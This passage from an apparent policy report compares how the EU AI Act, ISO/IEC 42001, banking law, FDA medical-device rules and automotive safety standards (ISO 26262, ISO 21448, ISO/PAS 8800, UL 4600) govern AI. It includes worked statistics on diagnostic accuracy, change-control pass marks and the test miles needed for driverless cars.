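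*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) goes further and argues that no annex could close the gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act, because the standard manages risk to the organisation while the Act addresses risk to people outside it. This is somewhat overstated, as ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess the effects of their AI on people and society. But the paper also cites a December 2025 newsletter from the European committee writing standards for the Act. The newsletter confirms that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, and the committee is preparing a separate standard for them.

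### The European Banking Authority's mapping

In 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works with national bank supervisors, compared the AI Act with existing law for banks and payment firms. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA described the results in a letter to the European Commission. The comparison covered one use of AI, assessing the creditworthiness of individuals and giving them credit scores.

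The EBA sorted the Act's requirements into three groups, according to how a bank may meet them:

- Some come with a derogation for banks. Under the Act, for instance, a bank fulfils most of the duty to have a quality management system by following the rules on internal governance in financial services law.
- Others a bank can integrate with what banking rules already require. It may, for example, combine the risk management process in Article 9 with the one it already runs.
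- The rest come with no such relief, even though banking law already covers the same subjects. They include human oversight, data governance and cybersecurity.

The EBA found no significant contradictions between the two bodies of law.

Its case for the exercise is that EU financial services law already addresses key requirements of the AI Act, so a bank can start from its existing policies and records and spend its time on what is missing. The absence of contradictions also helps, because a bank can't obey two contrary rules. The EBA's groups are more useful to a compliance team than a plain crosswalk, since they show what legally follows from a match.

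However, two laws that don't contradict each other may still have little in common, just as rules A and C in the invented example share nothing. This matters most in the third group, where a bank has to satisfy both laws in full. In data governance, for example, a bank's supervisor needs the records of past loans to be complete and accurate in order to trust the bank's risk reports. Article 10 also requires an examination of the training data for possible biases. If the bank has seldom lent to people who recently moved to the country, its records could be accurate and still be a poor basis for scoring them. The bank would need a separate analysis to find this out.

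Banks may also have less evidence to reuse than the legal texts suggest. The EBA says banking law covers data governance, but Linklaters reports that the European Central Bank found only a few firms that effectively applied data management standards and adjusted them to the needs of AI models.

The EBA compared texts, but did not check whether a banking supervisor and the authority enforcing the AI Act (which may be the same body in some countries) would both accept the evidence for one credit-scoring system. Dhiman thinks a single set of documents could serve for ISO certification, internal governance and the AI Act. It would contain the model's documentation, bias and performance tests, decision logs and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. This is plausible, but Dhiman acknowledges that no field study has tested it. Banks have little reason to hurry, because the Act's requirements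 for credit scoring now apply only from 2 December 2027.

The result also holds only for the use the EBA examined. The bank in the opening case wants its model to send payments, so it would need a new comparison.

### How far mappers agree

A crosswalk is a set of human judgments, so it matters whether a second expert would make the same ones. The best figures come from a related task. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently classified 87 requirements from the AI Act's high-risk articles to separate those that target AI-specific risks from the rest. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. People mapping a crosswalk would probably agree less often, because they have to choose among dozens of clauses in another document rather than a few categories.

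Many mappers don't measure agreement. *AppSec Core* (2026), which maps software security tasks to several standards, states more openly than most that one curator reviewed its mappings and no independent expert has yet done so. The curator's mappings did match an outside reference far better than links based on textual similarity, which is some evidence that careful reading improves the mappings.

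Language models could greatly reduce the work. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, tested five models at the Japan AI Safety Institute. Each model compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other policy documents, under fifteen headings such as data quality and transparency. For each heading, it scored how similar the two documents were, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). The scores varied substantially between models, especially for the heading on labelling AI-generated content.

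Three human experts then scored two of the nine pairs. Their scores generally had a standard deviation of 1 point or less, but the models' scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. On a six-step scale, a difference of that size could change a rating from "partial overlap" to "largely aligned".

The true disagreement may be larger than the study shows. Semitsu and colleagues had one model extract the relevant activities from every document, so all five models started from the same extracts. The experts also worked from those extracts and from summaries that models had written, which would tend to make their scores more similar. But several of the five models were small, and all are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer models may do considerably better.

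One safeguard is to check a language model's proposed matches against published mappings. *AspisAI* (2026) describes software that accepts a proposed match only if it is consistent with NIST's published references, and flags any other as a probable hallucination. This would catch invented clauses, but it would also reject correct matches missing from NIST's references and accept matches that repeat their mistakes.

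Estimates of how much the frameworks overlap depend on similar choices. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a scheme for AI in transport, merges 55 items from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from NIST's framework into twelve controls, or about thirteen items per control. That ratio may reflect the breadth of the controls more than the overlap between the frameworks, since a broad enough control can cover almost anything. The scheme also leaves out eight of the Act's obligations, which concern conformity assessment bodies, market surveillance authorities and CE marking. When two items deal with the same subject but require different actions, it keeps one as a separate extension linked to the nearest control. A company that implemented only the twelve controls would miss these extensions, which contain the requirements on which the frameworks differ.

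Measuring coverage across many documents can also miss relevant rules. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used a language model to score how thoroughly 684 federal AI documents covered 14 sectors and 24 risks. They chose the model after comparing it with human experts on only six documents. Finance and healthcare received relatively little coverage, although a panel of 272 experts rated both as highly vulnerable to AI risks. But the collection mostly excludes laws that apply to AI without being written for it, so Hung and colleagues caution that low coverage doesn't show that a sector lacks adequate rules.

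## Healthcare: intended purpose, clinical evidence and changes agreed in advance

A search for AI documents would miss many healthcare rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995, under a law that applies to devices with or without AI. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

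The rules start from a product's intended use, which is what the manufacturer says it is for. The FDA has authority over software only if its intended use makes it a device under the law. Congress excluded software for hospital administration, keeping patient records or encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA could therefore have authority over a language model that ranks patients by urgency, but not over the same model when it books appointments. The triage tool in the opening case is probably a device if the nurses see only a rank and can't check the reasons for it.

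The level of risk then determines how much the manufacturer has to show before sale. Most AI devices are in the middle of three risk classes and reach the market through the *510(k)* route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in intended use, technology and test results. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the *De Novo* route instead. High-risk devices need full approval, which requires clinical evidence.

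### Why an accuracy score can't be the pass mark

A stated purpose also settles which patients the evidence has to be about. This matters because, as with the triage tool earlier, flags are less often right where the illness is rarer. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and doctors use it on 1,000 patients:

| | 10% of patients are ill | 1% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
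| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 50% | About 8% |
| Correct results overall | 90% | 90% |

If p is the share of patients who are ill, the chance that a flag is correct is (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

The overall accuracy is the same in both columns, so it can't distinguish a fairly useful test from one whose flags are wrong eleven times out of twelve. Useless software can even score higher, since a program that never flags anyone is right 99% of the time where 1% of patients are ill. To make half the flags right in that population while still catching 90% of the ill patients, the manufacturer would have to raise the specificity to about 99.1%.

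Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. It may be fine if a radiologist takes a second look at the scan, and unacceptable if the patient goes straight to surgery. An assessor therefore can't base the acceptance criterion on a generic accuracy score.

The FDA mostly doesn't set a figure for AI devices in general either. Its guidance on planning changes to AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), asks manufacturers for their acceptance criteria and the clinical considerations they used to choose them. It recommends test data that represent the intended patients and settings, generally from different sites than the training data. The device rules therefore add a procedure for arriving at a number, in which the manufacturer proposes a criterion for a stated use and a reviewer outside the company can reject it.

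### Injury and unfairness

Manufacturers generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. A manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely each one is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and reduces the risks that exceed its limits. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and revises its estimates as reports come in after the device goes on sale. According to the FDA, the standard defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of people".

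Generic AI frameworks address a wider range of harms. Article 9 of the AI Act, for example, covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so it includes discrimination even when nobody is injured.

The two approaches can rank the same hazards differently. One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions to help with diagnosis. Suppose that doctors use it on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have darker skin, and that 1% of each group has melanoma. (Real rates differ between groups, and all the figures here are invented.)

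| Hazard | Result | Rank by probability and severity of injury | Rank by unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs make the software miss 4% of melanomas in all patients | 4 missed melanomas | 1 | 3 |
| The software misses a further 20% of melanomas on darker skin | 1 missed melanoma | 2 | 1 |
| The software rejects a quarter of photographs of darker skin, so patients have to come back | 125 extra visits, with little or no injury | 3 | 2 |

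If a manufacturer ranked hazards by total injury and could fix only one, it would fix the blurred photographs. But for a patient with darker skin and a melanoma, the performance gap is five times as likely as blur to cause a missed diagnosis.

Manufacturers can remove part of this conflict by estimating risk separately for each group. ISO 14971 doesn't prevent that, and the FDA encourages it by asking which high-risk subgroups need their own evaluation. The FDA also asks manufacturers to discuss "unintended bias" alongside harm when they plan changes. The rejected photographs are harder to deal with, because a wasted visit is a minor injury however the patients are grouped. It seems best to record both rankings and justify each decision against both, since a single combined score would hide the disagreement.

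### A change plan, step by step

Device regulators have traditionally assumed that a product will stay much as it was when they examined it. This is awkward for AI, because a manufacturer may want to retrain its model every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to include a *predetermined change control plan* in their applications, describing future changes and how they will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

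A plan has three parts. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version of the guidance, keeps all three. The 2024 version illustrates them with several hypothetical devices. One is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms.

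Under **planned modifications**, the manufacturer states what it will change and what performance it expects. In this example, it will retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original. It also has to say how often it expects to release updates, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

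The **modification protocol** describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. It includes the pass marks for the tests, and it must require the test data to be kept from the people developing the model.

The FDA's example uses letters in place of figures, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer has to show that the new version catches at least 88% of episodes. If the new version catches 90% in a test with 500 episodes, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 87%, so the new version fails. If it catches 90% in a test with 2,000 episodes, the lower end is just under 89%, so it passes. These calculations treat the original 90% as exact. The result depends on the size of the test as well as the margin, so a reviewer should want both in the protocol.

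The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If each version were compared only with the previous one, and a drop of up to two percentage points were allowed, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to about 80% without failing a test.

In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For the alarm, fewer interruptions might help nurses respond faster, but retraining could also make the model worse for patients who are rare in the new data. The manufacturer has to explain how the tests in the protocol would reveal this.

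If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases the model. If it fails for reasons connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.

In another version of the FDA's example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. This could be more valuable than the planned improvement, but the manufacturer would need a new application to claim it, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The manufacturer also needs a new application in an example about ventilator settings, where it makes a planned change but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A manufacturer that departs from its plan could face seizure of the product or an injunction.

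These plans suit a company that controls its own model. A company that builds a device on another developer's general-purpose model can't easily describe changes the developer has not yet decided to make. It would probably have to keep using a fixed version, or get the developer to agree to the protocol.

### The AI Act's rule on substantial modification

The AI Act also lets suppliers make some changes they planned in advance without a new conformity assessment. Article 43 requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the supplier determined at the first assessment and recorded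 in the technical documentation.

The intensive care alarm would probably come out the same way under both laws. Retraining it as planned would require no new review, and adding predictions would. But the laws differ in at least three ways:

- **Detail.** The Act requires a description of the planned changes and of how the system will continue to comply. The FDA's guidance is more specific, with a protocol and pass marks for each change.
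- **Unplanned changes.** The FDA's main concern is whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the Act, it is whether the change affects compliance with any of the high-risk requirements, including human oversight. If the manufacturer removed a screen that explains each alarm, the alarm might be just as accurate, but the change could still be substantial.
- **Who is responsible.** Under Article 25 of the Act, someone other than the original supplier who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the supplier's duties. A hospital that retrains a device on its own patients would need to consider this.

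According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a political agreement of May 2026 delays the start of the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules will cover most AI devices, because EU device law already requires a notified body to assess them, and will add to the existing duties under that law.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is less settled than its guidance on change plans. In January 2025 the agency published a 67-page draft on managing these devices from design to use. The draft covers user interfaces, risk and data, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its "B-list", behind the agency's main priorities. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview mentions final guidance on change plans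 and cybersecurity, but no final version of the 2025 draft.

### Recalls and clinical studies

Recalls give some evidence of how well the device rules work. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database. It found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

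Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the recall odds of devices with reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the recall odds of those from private companies.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. This appears to be strong support for clinical studies, though recall rates differed more by device type: manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software.

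Once Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other factors, the association with clinical evidence was much weaker. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their estimate may be too high. The two studies also aren't independent, because both drew their devices from the FDA's list.

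Thirty-one devices had reported usage problems, meaning that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. Of these, 12 (39%) were recalled, compared with 3.6% of the other devices. A benchmark of the model alone would not reveal such problems, which is a good reason to test devices with the people who will use them.

A "clinical study" may also report little detail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which examined the same 903 devices, found reported studies for 13 of the 43 that had been recalled. Only four of the 13 included details of the study design, two gave information on age groups, and one gave separate information for men and women.

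*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for stronger evidence and could link 34 of the AI devices authorised by early December 2025 to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main outcome measured was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Only three mainly measured something that matters directly to patients, such as deaths, serious illness or the ability to function.

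The title is too strong, because the researchers found trials only through links in the FDA's own summaries and would have missed any others. Not every device needs an outcome trial, either. Good evidence of accuracy may be enough for software that checks the placement of a feeding tube. But even if the search missed nine trials for every one it found, three-quarters of the devices would still have none.

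Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a recall can mean that monitoring worked, and a device with no recalls may have had little scrutiny. Manufacturers must report adverse events, but these reports depend on someone noticing that the device was at fault. If software misses slightly more cancers at one hospital than at another, each case may look to the doctor like an ordinary missed cancer. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform after deployment.

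### Generative AI

The device rules work best for products with a narrow purpose, and generative AI fits them poorly. As of September 2026, no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. In March, the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to a generative application for patients from RecovryAI, but this does not authorise its sale.

In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that this is not even draft guidance. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions for the public and suggests rating risk on two scales: what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical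 Trials, 2026) adds that software for patients may need tighter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less likely to recognise an error.

The paper proposes a "competency-based" approach to evaluation before sale, in which benchmark tests come first and clinical evidence confirms the results. This seems sensible for software that can give an unlimited variety of answers, since nobody could test them all. But it makes the choice of competencies crucial. A triage assistant might do well on questions about heart attacks and strokes and still fail to ask a confused patient the right follow-up question.

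The paper also raises the idea of master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build devices on. A master file would let a model's developer give the FDA confidential information that device manufacturers could refer to in their applications. This could save repeated work, but each manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe for its stated use.

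Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers sent the FDA hundreds of comments. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

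### What hospitals still have to check

The provider groups are right about much of the testing, because a hospital can't inspect the training data or repeat a large validation study. But the developer usually doesn't know how common a disease is in a particular ward, or what the nurses do when an alarm sounds. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis warning tool, made by Epic and used at more than half of US hospitals, that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital could find a problem like this in its own records.

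In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. Much of this resembles NIST's framework, but the guidance is addressed to hospitals, which can observe the tools in use, and it also applies to software outside the FDA's authority.

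Local testing is hard for small hospitals. If 1% of patients are urgent cases, a hospital needs records from about 10,000 patients to get 100 urgent cases. Even then, if the tool caught 90 of the 100, the hospital would know the tool's sensitivity only to within about six percentage points. Small hospitals would probably have to pool their results.

Another option is to start under close supervision and loosen it as evidence accumulates. Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026, described by Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Nolla Health's AI system may prescribe acne treatments from a short list. A physician has to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The physician then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

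These patient numbers limit what the pilot can show at each stage. If the physician found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The state also needs to decide in advance how many errors would stop the move to lighter supervision, because reaching the 100th patient is not evidence of safety on its own.

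## Road vehicles: hazard analysis and how much testing is enough

A carmaker has to rule out much rarer errors than the physicians in Utah do, because people in the United States drive about 90 million miles for every death on the road. Few companies could drive that far before selling a car, so safety engineers start by listing hazards, the ways a vehicle could hurt someone. They then decide how much protection each hazard needs and collect evidence that the protection works.

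ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 cover most of this work for cars that use AI. The hazard used here to compare them is a driverless car that fails to brake for a pedestrian crossing an unlit road at night.

### When a part breaks, and when nothing does

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: how badly it could injure someone (severity, S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where it could happen (exposure, E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). Together the ratings give an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. For the most severe injuries (S3), the levels are:

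| Exposure | C1: easy to control | C2: usually controllable | C3: hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

Hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph is rated S3. If the car spends a few per cent of its time in such places at night, exposure is E3. A driverless car has nobody to brake, and the pedestrian may have no time to jump clear, so controllability is C3, which gives level C. With an attentive driver, controllability might be C2, which gives level B. Removing the driver therefore raises the requirements even if the camera stays the same.

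The level determines how rigorously the company must design, review and test the parts involved. At level D, the target for random hardware failures that could cause the hazard is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. A driver-assistance architect interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) works to a failure rate of the same size. At an average of 30 mph, that rate is one failure in 3 billion miles. To meet such a target, engineers add self-tests for the camera, a second sensor, or a backup computer that can stop the car.

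None of these helps if every part works as designed and the car still fails to recognise a pedestrian. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings.

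ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm of this kind, where a function falls short without malfunctioning. Engineers look for weaknesses in the function and the conditions that trigger them, such as dark clothing, glare from a wet road or a person whose outline is partly hidden by a bicycle. They can then improve the sensors, slow the car at night or keep it off unlit roads. They also have to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, and argue that few remain. Making that argument is the hardest part, because engineers can't tell from a list of known triggers how many are missing.

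### Why a learned detector fits ISO 26262 badly

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify what a component must do, build it, and check the result against that specification. Nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian". It would have to include people in wheelchairs, children in costumes and someone carrying a mattress, and exclude posters and reflections of people. Developers instead train the model on labelled pictures, and it learns to identify pedestrians from whatever the pictures with that label have in common.

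The resulting errors differ from both kinds that ISO 26262 handles, random hardware faults and ordinary software bugs. Hardware faults occur at random, so engineers can estimate their rate and install a spare. But if a model misses a woman in a dark coat, a second copy of the model will miss her too, and so will every other car in the fleet. Ordinary software bugs are also repeatable, but a programmer can find the faulty line, fix it and expect the fix to hold. A neural network has no faulty line to fix, and retraining it on more dark coats could make it worse at something else.

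Some familiar checks also lose their value for neural networks. Testers of safety software often measure how much of the code their tests have run, but a typical network performs the same calculations on every picture. A test on a single photograph could therefore run nearly all of the code without showing how the network would handle the next one.

### The repair in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two older standards to AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less international agreement than a full standard.) *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains when each standard applies. Engineers first identify the parts of the design that ISO 26262 still fits. The AI system and its models come under ISO/PAS 8800, which gives them a separate development cycle within the vehicle's. ISO 21448 also applies when the function depends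 on complex sensors, as pedestrian detection does. The paper's case study, a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, does not need ISO 21448.

The developers describe the model's *input space*, the range of conditions in which it has to work, instead of writing a complete specification. For the pedestrian, this might cover light levels, distances, clothing, weather and body positions. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they derive the model's safety requirements from this description, the requirements that the vehicle's design imposes on it, and weaknesses found in analysis or in use. The safety requirements also cover the data. If the car will drive on unlit roads, the training and test sets need enough examples of people on unlit roads, and someone has to check the labels.

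This moves much of the safety work from code to data and tools, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes. But ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, and the paper argues that the older standards don't supply this for cars that drive themselves under set conditions.

As an invented example, suppose a company will accept one serious collision with a pedestrian at night per 100 million miles, and a car meets a pedestrian crossing in the dark once every 100 miles. The car may then fail in only one of a million encounters. If a separate radar system stops the car in 99% of the cases that the camera misses, the camera may fail once in 10,000 encounters. This looser target holds only if the two systems fail for different reasons. If heavy rain blinds both, the camera's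 target in the rain moves back towards one in a million.

Two cross-industry documents address the same difficulty. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI components by how they are used and by how well existing safety methods fit them. Some components can follow the existing standards. For others, engineers can identify the properties that matter and find methods to demonstrate them. For a last group, no adequate methods are known. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the follow-on project, is meant to turn this analysis into requirements, with guidance and worked examples. Neither document sets a limit on missed pedestrians, and they mainly help a carmaker decide early whether a component can be assigned a safety requirement at all, and describe ways to surround it with simpler parts that can.

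The carmaker in the opening case could use this approach for voice control. If the language model misunderstands a request and switches off the headlights on a dark road, people could die. Ordinary software could refuse that command whenever the car is moving at night, whatever the model outputs. The safety requirement would then fall mostly on a few lines of code that engineers can check completely. This also helps when the model's developer knew nothing about the car.

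A pedestrian detector is harder to surround in this way. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that would serve as an independent safety mechanism under ISO 26262. It checks an AI component's outputs against formal rules while the vehicle is running and logs violations so that engineers can improve the model. A rule might catch a pedestrian who vanishes from one frame to the next, but not one the model never detected, unless the monitor could compare the outputs with another sensor.

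### A safety case for the whole car

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the autonomous product as a whole. It requires the company to write a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe enough for a stated use and setting, with evidence for each step. The standard has long lists of topics the argument must address, and it requires independent assessment. It sets no crash rate and prescribes no particular sensor or test.

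In the pedestrian example, the top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to people crossing unlit roads at up to 40 mph. The safety case would support this claim with the hardware analysis from ISO 26262, the trigger conditions from ISO 21448, and the data and test results from ISO/PAS 8800. It also has to cover matters that don't clearly belong to any one of these standards, such as who cleans the camera and what happens when a software update arrives.

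The company also chooses measurements that would show, after release, if part of the argument is wrong. If the case assumes that the camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the company could count how often the radar or lidar detects a pedestrian the camera missed. A miss rate well above that would undermine the claim before anyone was hurt. A company writing mainly to win approval can easily neglect these measurements, so an assessor should ask for the counts as well as the argument.

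### How far is far enough

Test driving seems the most direct evidence, and it is possible to calculate how much of it a company would need. Suppose fatal failures happen independently and at a constant rate per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rate × n). To be confident at level C that the true rate is below some limit, the company needs a distance at which a car exactly at the limit would have a clean record with a probability of only 1 − C:

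e^(−rate × n) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / rate

In 2013 the US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 miles without a death. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, n is about 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by the American research organisation RAND, made this calculation well known. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Using the 2025 rate of 1.10, reported in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), reduces the distance only to 272 million miles.

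The distance depends heavily on what the company wants to show:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 77 injuries per 100 million miles, none observed | 3.9 million |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, none observed | 275 million |
| The same, with one death observed | 435 million |
| Fewer than 0.71 deaths per 100 million miles, none observed, with a safety factor of 2 | 844 million |
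| A death rate 20% below the 2013 human rate, with deaths at the expected frequency | About 5 billion |

The 844 million figure comes from *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025). The figure in the last row is RAND's, and it is so large because the company has to distinguish between two similar death rates. Over 5 billion miles, the company would expect about 43 deaths at the better rate and 54 at the human rate.

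The formula assumes a constant rate, which requires the same software on the same mix of roads and weather, so strictly speaking a major update restarts the count. A company that drives its 275 million miles in sunny suburbs learns little about unlit roads in the rain. The required distance also depends on the benchmark. The 1.09 figure is a rate of deaths, whereas a company usually counts the crashes its cars are in, and one crash can involve several vehicles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted human drivers in fatal crashes in four US urban areas, excluding motorways. Their figures work out at about 2.2 per 100 million miles, which would cut the required distance to about 136 million miles.

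### What other evidence can add

A company usually has some evidence of safety before road testing begins, and that evidence can shorten the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) combines test miles with earlier confidence in the design, and in one example needs 69 million fatality-free miles where RAND's method needs 275 million. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), shows that the same approach can require far more miles than RAND's if that confidence is low. A safety case helps by giving an assessor reasons for the starting confidence, which others can then examine.

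Simulation and track tests can concentrate on rare events. For example, a simulator can produce thousands of pedestrians in dark coats in an afternoon. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations, as ISO 21448 calls for. It is much easier to show this way that a system is bad than to confirm that it is good, because a simulated pedestrian may be easier to see than a real one.

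Near misses are more common than crashes, so their rate can be estimated sooner. They are useful only if fewer near misses mean fewer crashes, and that link can fail for the hazard being assessed. For example, a car records a near miss when it brakes late for a pedestrian, but it may record nothing when it passes close to a pedestrian it never detected.

### What a driverless fleet has shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven enough miles for some of these comparisons. The best independent one is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers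 in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

No one died in any of the Waymo crashes, but this is weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. At the human rate, it would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet with that rate would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

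Waymo publishes more recent figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The 95% figure compares about 3 actual crashes with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. With so few crashes, chance variation gives a range of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

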